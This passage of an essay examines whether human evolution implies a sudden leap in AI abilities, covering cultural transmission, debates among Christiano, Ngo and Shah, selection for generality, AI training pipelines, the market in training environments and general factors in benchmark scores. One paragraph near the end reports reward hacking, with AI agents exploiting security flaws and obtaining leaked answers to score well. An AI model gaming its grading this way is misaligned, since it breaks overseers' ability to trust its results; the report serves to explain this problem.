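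The chain calculation can allow for this. Suppose a learner has to copy every step of a technique correctly and has the same chance of success at each. The expected number of people who ever have the technique is then:

| Steps in the technique | 95% accuracy per step | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 34 | 334 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 15 | 143 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 6 | 56 |

If learners copy each step with 95% accuracy, a three-step technique can last for several generations, but an 18-step one will probably be lost the first time it is passed on. Real learners do better because they can watch many times and correct their mistakes. Still, a species could have many simple traditions without ever building up elaborate ones, as is roughly true of chimpanzees. Copying accuracy presumably depends on memory, attention and language, so better copying may be partly a result of greater mental capacity rather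 than a separate explanation for the human advantage.

### A bottleneck between generations

Quintin Pope uses the cultural account to argue that we can't infer from the human leap how suddenly AI will improve. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope observes that most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only their genes reliably pass to the next generation, and genes change slowly. Culture let humans pass on what they learned as well.

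Pope estimates the size of the effect by supposing that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation of 20 years. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate is very rough, since it assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. But if it is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

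In Pope's view, AI training never had this bottleneck. A training method comparable to evolution would train millions of small models, delete each one, and use the results only to slightly change the design of the next batch. Developers instead use most of their computing power to train one large model. They usually start each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the previous one that reusing the earlier training would add relatively little. A future system therefore has no huge store of wasted learning to make use of. Pope accepts that AI could take off quickly in other ways, for example by doing AI research or collecting its own training data.

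This objection to the simple analogy between human evolution and AI is strong but incomplete. A model with fixed weights loses most of what it works out in use unless developers put it into later training, so AI also has a bottleneck, though a much smaller one. A reader of Pope's essay also replied that humans seem to have made a second leap once enough people with modern minds lived together, and that getting past the first bottleneck does not explain it.

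Learners also need minds that can use culture. The bonobo that grew up with human language did not learn to talk like a child, and Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that apes fall short of children even when they get more social teaching. Learning from others can be harder than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else.

Ngo gives a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would be of little use to them without human-level general and social skills, and a 15% chance that the main reason is that animals without those skills could not evolve anything so complex. Ngo gives the remaining 45% to the possibility that natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills. If culture depends on other abilities, the human leap is still relevant to AI, because an AI system might also gain an important skill quite suddenly once it had the prerequisites.

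Step 2 is therefore true in a weaker form than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. Humans kept the basic design of a primate brain, but tripling its neurons took millions of years and a lot of extra food. Much of the difference between a nuclear engineer and a chimpanzee also came later, from other people. A fairer test of the biological change would compare the chimpanzee with a person who had learned nothing from anyone, and that person could not build a power plant either.

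## What it means to optimise for generality, and whether evolution did

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument are that evolution was not selecting for generality and that AI developers are. People use "selecting for generality" in at least three senses: rewarding ability at many kinds of task, rewarding the ability to learn new ones, or having someone outside the process compare its results and keep those useful for the most purposes. The table applies each sense to an imaginary monkey breeder.

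| Sense | What decides the outcome | What the breeder would do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training | Scores on many kinds of task | Set every generation the same hundred kinds of puzzle and breed from the monkeys with the best totals |
| Selection for learning | How well an individual picks up tasks it has not met | Invent new puzzles for each generation and breed from the monkeys that improve fastest |
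| Selection among designs | Whether a whole design proves broadly useful | Breed several colonies by different methods and continue only with the most useful colony |

Monkeys bred to solve puzzles could turn out quite differently depending on how the breeder selects them. Selecting on a hundred fixed puzzles might produce a separate instinct for each one, without making the monkeys any better at learning. Such instincts are much harder to evolve if the puzzles are new in each generation, because no ancestor has faced them. Selection among designs, such as choosing one colony out of eight, depends on what the breeder finds useful. It takes only one decision, compared with the thousands needed to breed the eight colonies.

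Selection for learning involves two processes, one inside the other. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* presents Steven Byrnes's distinction between an outer algorithm, which searches, and the inner algorithm it finds. In evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is whatever the brain does during an animal's life. Evolution selects for learning when it keeps the brains that learn well.

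### When breadth is the target

Any of the three might be only a stronger version of something nature already did. It would be new in kind if breadth was a by-product before and is now selected for directly. One way to tell is to imagine an animal that becomes able to do one more kind of task and is otherwise unchanged. Under the breeder's broad training, it would score higher if that task was among the puzzles. In the wild, it would leave more offspring only if the task came up in its life and mattered, so an ape that could also do long division would leave no more offspring than before.

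By-products can still improve steadily. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, give the classic equation for how selection changes the average traits of a population. In a simplified notation it is

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average value of each trait, and β is the strength of direct selection on each trait. G describes how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

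Suppose two traits, breadth and skill at an animal's usual tasks, each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If selection acts only on skill, with a strength of 0.2, skill rises by 0.2 per generation. Breadth also rises, by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, although selection does not act on it directly. If selection also acted on breadth with a strength of 0.2, breadth would rise by 0.3.

Making breadth a target would therefore triple its growth in this example, but breadth was already growing as smoothly as the skill that selection favoured. A by-product can speed up suddenly only if selection on the other traits changes or the correlations between traits change.

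### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano thinks selection did change, and gives this as the reason why human abilities grew so abruptly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". It has four steps:

1. A chimpanzee's life mostly rewards abilities unrelated to technology, science or the accumulation of culture. There is some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But there is so little that a simple change to a chimpanzee might make it much better at these things.
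2. What selection favours can shift over evolutionary time. As a creature and its surroundings change, a skill that made no difference to its offspring can quickly begin to matter.
3. Selection cannot look ahead. A skill that would make an animal's remote descendants masters of the planet spreads only if it helps its carriers now.
4. Human intelligence is extremely valuable to groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing their knowledge to the next generation.

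Christiano concludes that evolution was selecting for something quite different from world domination, so the human case is weak evidence about what happens when people select for usefulness throughout. He accepts that the target often shifts similarly during the training of a single AI system, but does not think this happens to the field as a whole.

The argument is compatible with humans being far more general than chimpanzees, as Sammy Martin points out in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Martin distinguishes the claim that we can compare evolved minds by their generality from the claim that evolution was selecting for generality reasonably hard before humans appeared. Martin worries that people conflate the two, so that anyone who denies the second seems to deny the first. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that Yudkowsky and Soares also thought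 evolution had selected only weakly for general intelligence, so both sides of the takeoff debate accept something like step 3.

In Martin's version, evolution increased intelligence "only indirectly and intermittently", by rewarding success in social competition. It then briefly selected for intelligence itself, which grew very quickly but without a jump. Martin compares this to the sudden arrival of powered flight.

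### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Richard Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking why no other species has anything like human culture. He gives three possible explanations, which have different implications about evolution, and calls his probabilities for them very rough.

Advanced culture may be of little use to a species without roughly human general and social skills (40%). In that case, culture became valuable abruptly, once those skills made copying accurate enough. Selecting for it earlier would have achieved little, so evolution did not neglect it. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar has linked the growth of the human brain to group size.

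Ngo finds it hardest to judge whether cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills (15%). An infant's ability to learn language looks very sophisticated, and might have needed a lot of earlier selection for general thinking. But grammar might just reflect ways of thinking our ancestors already had.

The explanation that best fits Christiano's argument is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills (45%). The first animal with a talent for language gains nothing from it, because it has no one to talk to. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may give nothing in return.

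Suppose an animal teaches 49 others a way of getting food. Teaching leaves it with 0.1 fewer offspring, and each pupil gains 0.02, so the pupils gain 0.98 in total. The group is much better off, but a gene for teaching would die out if the pupils were unrelated to the teacher. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads if r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper is related to those it helps, b is the number of offspring they gain and c is the number the helper loses. If the pupils were all the teacher's first cousins, r would be 1/8 and r × b would be about 0.12. This is more than 0.1, so teaching would spread.

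Ngo raises kin groups as an objection to this explanation. Many kinds of altruism seem to have started among relatives and spread from there, and the biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language did too. Chimpanzees already help one another in some ways, so it is odd that they didn't evolve early forms of culture if these would have been even more useful to them. Ngo still considers this explanation the most likely, because it seems plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

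### Not selecting for something and being bad at it

Ngo had asked whether evolution "missed" something simple, and whether AI researchers might miss things too. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to this framing. He took Christiano's point to be that evolution was not trying to produce culture, which is different from trying and doing it badly. Shah would have preferred to avoid words like "trying" and discuss only what selection favours.

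He illustrated this with a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. Years of physics have made the student good at mathematics, so the algebra comes quickly. A graph of the student's algebra ability would show a sudden jump, but it would be strange to blame this on an oversight in how the student had been learning algebra, since the student had been learning physics. Shah also asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little more culture would have more young, since if it would not, there was no reproductive advantage for selection to miss.

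Ngo replied that one can say either that evolution was selecting for something other than reproduction or that it was selecting badly for reproduction. Both describe the same facts, because culture eventually helps a species to reproduce.

Shah's description fits natural selection better, since selection has no foresight. But it does not settle Ngo's main question of whether there was a smoother route to human abilities that evolution never took.

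Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the two issues. Suppose somebody kept breeding the monkeys that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until their descendants built one. The breeder would select among the same small inherited differences that natural selection acts on, but with a different target. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' abilities should grow much more evenly than our ancestors' did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress about as uneven as in humans. Shah expected smoother progress, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

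No monkey is any closer than another to building a blast furnace, so at first they would all score zero and the breeder would have no basis for choosing between them. The breeder would have to reward something else, such as using tools or watching others carefully, and would need to know that these lead to technology. We know they do because we have seen it happen in humans. Ngo doubts that anyone would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. The breeder therefore needs both the right target and a way to measure the first small steps towards it.

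### What ordinary animals' lives reward

Christiano's argument is about technology, science and culture. Natural selection seems to have favoured breadth in general much more than it favoured ability in those areas. An animal has to find food, avoid predators, get on with its neighbours and raise young, and failing badly at any of these can end its line. Ngo notes that organisms must be well-rounded to survive, whereas people can fill in for whatever an AI system cannot do. The review that describes Byrnes's scheme similarly contrasts the many demands on an animal with AI systems trained for single tasks such as classifying images, though it was describing AI in 2021. If optimising for generality means training on a broad range of tasks, evolution arguably did so long before there were apes, but only on tasks that came up in the animals' lives.

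Evolution also selected for learning. Although brains use a lot of energy, animals have brains that can learn during their lifetimes because ancestors that learned left more offspring. The learning that helped them reproduce was mostly about a limited range of things, such as where the fruit is this year or which rival has a new ally. But the ability can extend further, as it did in the chimpanzees that learned numerals.

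Chimpanzees may have faced some of the same pressure towards flexibility as our ancestors. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* (2020) links more varied chimpanzee behaviour to more variable surroundings. The evidence across primates is mixed. One study the paper cites found more innovation in species from more variable climates, but a repeat with more species did not. If the link is real, stronger selection for learning in humans would be a difference of degree, and step 3 would be too strong even for chimpanzees.

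### Whether selection favoured flexibility in our ancestors

According to several theories of human evolution, selection favoured flexibility itself. The most direct is that our ancestors came to rely on thinking to survive. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes this "cognitive niche", in which selection favoured "improvisational intelligence" because the benefits of the many solutions it produced outweighed its disadvantages. This is very nearly selection for learning as the table defines it.

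Another theory is that changing climates played the main role. According to *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, how fast conditions varied mattered more than whether our ancestors lived in grassland or woodland. No fixed instinct suits a place that is a lake in one era and a desert in another, so selection would favour animals that could adjust.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, object that a fluctuating climate rewards adaptability without pushing a species in any one direction. The fluctuations also affected every African mammal, but only one lineage developed advanced technology. Ben-Dor and Barkai are not neutral, because they favour their own theory that hunters killed off the largest animals and had to become cleverer to catch smaller, quicker ones, but their objection does not depend on that theory.

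Ben-Dor and Barkai also point out that the fossil record of human brains is unusual. In a survey of 251 sequences of fossil traits, sustained change in one direction best described only 5%, or 13% with more sensitive methods. Such episodes are usually too rare or too short to detect, often lasting less than about 10,000 years. Human brain size began to rise about two million years ago and, with some pauses, kept rising for most of the time since. If a bigger brain had always brought the same benefit, growth should have stopped once the drawbacks of a little more brain outweighed that benefit. Ben-Dor and Barkai infer that the problem our ancestors faced must have kept growing too.

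Competition with other people could have driven the evolution of greater intelligence. As each generation became better at forming alliances and seeing through tricks, the next needed to be better still. But researchers often estimate how demanding social life was from brain size, which is what they want to explain. Such competition would also have selected for something narrower than generality. Skill at outwitting people might help with metallurgy, but only as a by-product.

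*The origins of human cumulative culture* challenges Christiano more directly. It proposes that as our ancestors came to depend on skilled foraging, selection favoured efficient transmission of culture, which produced the more advanced forms of human cooperation and thought. If so, evolution did select for cultural accumulation in humans, though perhaps not in chimpanzees. This fits Christiano's second step, since he expected the target to shift, but it would mean that "evolution was not selecting for it" is true only of the period before the human leap.

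Some writers doubt that practical needs can explain the human mind. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* recounts that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could see no evolutionary advantage in music and art. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) similarly argues that human intelligence far exceeds what life on the savannah required. This supports the by-product view, but people on the savannah also had to deal with other humans, which may have been harder than dealing with predators.

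### A model in which the large brain is a by-product

A mathematical model in González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, supports the by-product view. It reproduces the increase in brain size from *Australopithecus* to modern humans without any direct selection for bigger brains.

The model follows females who divide their energy between brain, body and reproductive tissue as they grow. The brain learns and stores skills, which bring in energy. Only the number of follicles close to releasing an egg directly affects how many young a female has. Brains become larger because, under certain conditions, mutations that increase the number of these follicles also tend to increase brain size. In the earlier equation, β is zero for brain size, so the increase comes entirely from its genetic covariance with follicle number, which is part of G.

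González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model reaches modern human brain and body sizes when individuals face 60% of the challenges of getting energy alone and 30% in cooperating pairs, and the remaining 10% are competition between groups. Skilled individuals must also keep benefiting from further learning, as they might if they had a growing store of culture to learn from. In the model, hard surroundings and culture cause the brain to grow by changing how individuals develop. If the ancestors start out with small bodies, the correlation reverses and the brain shrinks.

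The model finds no direct selection for brain size partly because it assumes that brain size does not affect survival, so a larger brain cannot help an individual escape predators. It also assumes that females reproduce by cloning. The model matches some of the fossil record poorly. For example, it predicts that Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call its answer relatively uncertain and plan to compare the model with others.

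Total selection, unlike direct selection, includes a trait's effects through other traits. Early in the simulated expansion, total selection for a larger brain was usually positive, because a larger brain increased skill, which brought in energy that could go towards having young.

The meaning of step 3 depends on this distinction. If only direct selection counts, nearly every trait of every animal is a by-product of selection for survival and fertility, and step 3 is true but trivial. By the same standard, only the loss or the reward is a target in AI training, and step 4 would fail. The argument is more interesting if a trait counts as a target whenever having more of it reliably improves the score, directly or indirectly. On that reading, evolution did select for learning, at least in our ancestors and to some extent in other animals.

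### Whether broadly able species last longer

The closest thing in nature to a breeder who compares whole designs is that some species survive and others die out. If more broadly able species tended to outlast the rest, they would gradually make up a larger share of all species, even if individuals gained little from having broad abilities.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that there is no sign that evolution optimised for generality. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs spared animals with small bodies, varied diets and burrows to hide in, and mammals' brains grew only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Humans have also invented several ways to wipe themselves out.

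The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because it compares a whole group of species with a single one. Every living lineage goes back equally far, so the figure mostly shows how little horseshoe crabs have changed. Klotz's evidence on mammals is better. Mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have fewer young, which take longer to develop. But birds with larger brains die at lower rates in the wild, so a large brain can help an individual survive while putting its species at greater risk.

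Klotz's evidence suggests that nothing in nature reliably preserved the more general designs. It does not show that evolution failed to reward intelligence, because natural selection works mainly through how many offspring individuals leave, not how long their species lasts. The survival of whole species also seems to have played a minor part in the growth of the human brain. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an estimate that 64% to 88% of the increase happened within lineages, depending on how the fossils are divided into species. That leaves at most 36% for the replacement of smaller-brained species by larger-brained ones.

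Step 3 is therefore most convincing for selection among designs. No animal breeder, asteroid or ice age ever selected, from several kinds of mind, the one useful for the most purposes, whereas a company can do this every few months. In broad training and selection for learning, AI developers would be doing something evolution also did, but over a far wider range of tasks and with some idea of the result they wanted.

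## Whether AI training selects for generality

The leading AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so the most detailed accounts come from developers of open models, which are somewhat less capable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), one of the fullest, describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. That model was trained in stages that most developers now use in some form, and each stage selects for something different.

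### Pretraining

The K2 team first trained the model to predict the next token, or word fragment, in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. The loss measures only how good the predictions are, so in the strict sense every skill the model acquires while learning to predict is a by-product.

By the looser standard, under which a trait is a target if having more of it reliably improves the score, pretraining does select for breadth, because the overall loss is an average over all kinds of text:

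L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text that is of kind i, and Lᵢ is the model's loss on it. Suppose chess games make up 0.1% of the text, and the model learns enough chess to cut its loss on them from 2 to 1.5. The overall loss falls by 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Gradient descent can act on even this tiny reduction, because every example that contains chess pushes the weights towards better chess.

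The breadth of a model's skills comes from the text it is trained on. Pretraining hardly selects for skills that leave few traces in writing, such as judging by feel whether a bolt is tight.

Training does select for a brief kind of learning, which researchers call in-context learning. If a passage introduces an unfamiliar notation near the start, a model that picks it up will predict the rest better. The model's weights stay the same, and it loses what it picked up when the passage ends. The K2 team first used passages of about 8,000 tokens. They then continued with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and lengthened the passages in steps to 512,000 tokens, which gave the model more to gain from learning as it read.

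Developers also make choices before the main run begins. The K2 team chose its mixture of text by predicting the benchmark scores that different mixtures would produce at full scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using trial runs of increasing size to guide the large one. This selection among designs affects even pretraining, whose loss does not measure performance on tasks.

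### Instruction training

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what people ask, so developers train it on demonstrations, each a request followed by a good response. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA describes demonstrations that cover reasoning, conversation, safety, long documents and the use of software tools. This trains the model on a broad but fixed set of tasks. However, the model is scored on how closely it matches the demonstrations, whether or not its own answer would work.

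Developers also use demonstrations to fix particular weaknesses. The K2 team saved its final round of demonstrations until after reinforcement learning, when tests had shown what the model still did badly. For example, it struggled with unfamiliar versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps.

### Reinforcement learning

For this stage, developers need environments, which are settings where the model can act, such as a folder of program code or a copy of a website. Each environment comes with one or more tasks and a way to grade them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and a program checks its answer.

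NVIDIA used to train on different tasks in separate stages, but often found that a later stage damaged abilities from an earlier one. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all the tasks at once worked better. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company used 21 environments, ranging from mathematics and coding to puzzles and safety. When it trained on only one environment, scores on other benchmarks fell severely. The environments for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also include office work and search. This training is broad because one set of weights has to do well at all the tasks.

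Other developers train specialist models and combine them. The K2 team trained five copies of its model separately, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of each copy's gains. DeepSeek trained its final model to imitate more than 40 specialised "teacher" models. The specialists' training did not reward them for becoming broader. Their breadth came from pretraining, and the developers combined the specialised skills afterwards.

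Reinforcement learning also has difficulty teaching abilities that a model lacks completely. The usual method compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2%, this chance is 28% for 16 attempts, the number NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 73% for 64. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model could already solve at least 2–3% of the time.

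The monkey breeder had the same problem at the start. AI developers can avoid it by starting with easier tasks. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks of different difficulty and dropping each one once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

### The market in environments

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, around the start of 2026, and collected these prices:

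| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. That is still small compared with the cost of computing, which they estimate at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

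SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, counted more than 35 companies selling training environments. It reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, but this covers all kinds of training data, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

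Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Much of the growth is now in office work, such as filing expense reports, making spreadsheets and updating customer records. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that AI labs care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

Developers also generate environments automatically. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes software that produced 1,000 environments for everyday activities such as shopping and travel, and the environments in *Agent-World* (2026) are sorted under more than 2,000 detailed labels. At DeepSeek, AI agents turn public software projects into tasks, and other agents attempt them and look for faults. The company also trains its model to write new tasks, and rewards it when they are difficult and free of errors.

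Training in more environments does not necessarily cover a wider range of subjects. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments, whereas NVIDIA's 21 covered many different subjects. "Environment" means different things in the two cases. A coding environment often contains a single task, so the 120,000 may all be variations on repairing software.

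### Choosing between models

After training, developers compare the results and decide which methods to keep. DeepSeek's main comparison of its finished model with rivals gives 19 scores, ten of them for programming or cybersecurity. None of the 19 measures whether a model can spend a month learning an unfamiliar job.

Foody (2026), chief executive of the training-data company Mercor, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI labs "want models that do economically valuable work". A model that is useful in more occupations has more potential customers, which also favours breadth. But a company can do very well from one lucrative skill, such as programming.

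Developers' choice among designs can pass on only a little information. Choosing the best of eight designs supplies three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), so a hundred such choices would supply 300. DeepSeek's model has more than 500 billion weights, which pretraining updated about 450,000 times, using roughly 100 million tokens for each update. Almost all the detail in a model therefore comes from the loss and the rewards. Developers' choices still matter because they determine what the model trains on, where a few bits can make a great difference.

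### Systems built for breadth or for learning

Between 2019 and 2023, DeepMind aimed at generality more directly in several systems. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being told the rules. It used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so only the method was general. Gato (2022) is a clear case of broad training, because a single network was trained to imitate examples of 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

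XLand (2021) was a simulated world that generated its own games. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 of them and found that the agents could cope with some games they had never played, including hide and seek. Their successor, AdA (2023), is the clearest case of selection for the ability to learn. AdA had several attempts at each new problem and could remember the earlier ones, and training rewarded it for how well it did across all its attempts.

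This makes experimenting worthwhile. Suppose an agent has five attempts at a puzzle. If it guesses each time and is right half the time, its expected score is 2.5. If it uses the first attempt to find out how the puzzle works and then solves it on the other four, it scores 4. AdA learned to explore this way, and adapted to new problems in its simulated world about as quickly as people did.

Recent work has continued both approaches. The start-up General Intuition is training agents on video-game recordings from a collection that grows by about two billion clips a year (Dina, 2026, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*). *LatentGym* (2026) applies a method similar to AdA's to a language model, training it on sequences of related games, such as number guessing, in which experience of one game can help with the next. After this training, a small model was much better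 at gathering useful information in number guessing and at acting on it.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has started a company called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Projects like this are still small compared with the training of mainstream language models, which covers far more text and tasks but rarely rewards learning for its own sake.

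### The case that this is new in kind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say publicly that they want to build artificial general intelligence. Stating this aim affects what people fund, though it does not itself change a model's weights. Developers can invest for years in an ability that is not yet useful, whereas natural selection cannot favour an ability because it will be useful later.

Developers can also look for weaknesses and correct them. DeepSeek collects examples of its model failing at its employees' work, reconstructs the situations and trains the model on them. Nobody does this for a species in the wild, so a chimpanzee that is bad at some task gets extra practice only if its circumstances happen to require it.

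Developers can test for generality directly by keeping some tasks out of training. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training a model on 1,000 tasks in a simulated workplace, then testing it on 150 others and on outside benchmarks not used in training. The tests were meant to show whether the model had learned general skills or just tricks that worked in that workplace. If a developer repeatedly keeps the methods that do best on such tests, it is selecting for the ability to carry skills over to new tasks, at least in its choice of designs.

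### The case that developers are buying skills one at a time

The market in environments suggests a less ambitious process. For example, EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train a Chinese model, and its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices Barber and Denain report, the training tasks would have cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, or roughly $34,000 to $345,000 per percentage point gained, excluding computing.

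Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for why models improve at many things together. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the improvements, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay for each because customers want it. Epoch AI treats the heavy spending on specialised training environments as evidence for the contingent world, but notes that developers might spend the same money if each environment also improved performance elsewhere. The spending therefore shows that developers want particular skills, but not whether they also get a more general one.

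Some environment builders do try to train something more general. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar enough to draw on common skills. DeepSeek left its training algorithms unchanged in its latest reinforcement learning and related training, so it credits essentially all the gains to the scale, diversity and reliable grading of its data and environments. This suggests that variety helps, but DeepSeek doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of having more tasks.

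In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky conceded that people were already trying to optimise for generality, citing MuZero and GPT-3, an early large language model. But he thought the result was "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, each system beat chimpanzees across a wide range of tasks (Atari games for MuZero, text for GPT-3) but was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He attributed this to gradient descent, which can absorb shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees.

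The examples are now old. DeepSeek's model has a rating of 3471 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, a level that very few people reach, so "shallow" no longer describes the difficulty of the tasks AI can do. The word might still describe how AI does them, because a model that has learned a vast number of patterns can be broad and highly skilled but still learn new kinds of task poorly. Yudkowsky's remark matters for step 4 because it distinguishes what developers are trying to produce from what their methods produce.

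In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo suggests that developers may know which abilities they want but be unable to specify them to the training process, because good feedback is scarce or the right environments are hard to build. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification". Developers might then train on whatever is easiest to measure, as long as it seems to require intelligence, and hope that the skills generalise. AI training could then repeat some of evolution's mistakes.

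Misspecification already happens on a small scale when models get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek reports that its agents exploited security flaws and obtained leaked answers from services that distribute software. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that preventing such cheating was the most important quality of an environment. Checking whether a program passes its tests is far easier than checking whether a model has become better at learning, so the problem is likely to be worse for generality than for coding.

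### How far step 4 is true in each sense

Step 4 is true of broad training, which covers a far wider range of tasks than any animal faces. The range is skewed, though, because developers favour tasks that computers can grade and customers will pay for.

AI training selects much less strongly for the ability to learn. Models benefit from learning within a passage, and an agent repairing an unfamiliar program must first find out how it works. DeepSeek's model can handle a context of up to a million tokens while doing this. But a finished model's weights don't change during use, and the usual rewards don't depend on how easily it could learn a new occupation over several months. Evolution favoured brains that keep learning for decades, so in this respect it may have selected for generality more strongly than AI developers do.

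Developers do select for learning at one other point, when they compare ways of building and training a network. The K2 team reports that a new design nearly matched a conventional model trained on the same data while using a seventh as many weights for each token. Developers tend to keep designs that learn more from the same amount of computing and reuse them in future models. This improves how well networks learn during training, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished model better at learning.

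Step 4 is most clearly true of selection among designs, which has no close equivalent in natural selection. But developers can judge which system is most useful only as well as their tests and sales figures allow, and these reward prepared skills as much as the ability to learn.

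## Whether AI abilities rise together

If developers select for breadth, a model that scores higher than its rivals in mathematics should usually score higher in programming and reading too. The scores developers publish on dozens of benchmarks mostly fit this pattern. But the same pattern would appear if developers were teaching many separate skills at once, and telling these two possibilities apart is much harder than finding the pattern.

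### Finding one dimension in many scores

The usual tool for testing whether abilities rise together is principal component analysis. Suppose 50 models have each taken two tests, and each model is plotted as a point, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along the cloud's length, which passes close to all the points. A model's position on this line is a weighted sum of its two scores, and this one number carries nearly all the information in both. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation.

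The calculation is the same with 14 tests, though nobody can draw the cloud. Researchers usually rescale the tests so that each varies by the same amount, then report the share of the total variation that lies along the first component. For human test scores, psychologists call this component the general factor, and its share is typically 40–60%.

A single factor tends to account for more of the variation in AI models' scores. Krakauer summarises a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who compared 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled knowledge that people acquire by study. They found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar things.

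Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair ordered the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

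Krakauer's own study has the highest figure, with the first component capturing 90% of the variation. The study covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. The main analysis, which produced the 90% figure, therefore uses five tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science) and the 19 models with results on all of them.

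### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, without the science test:

| Period | Models | Variation on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
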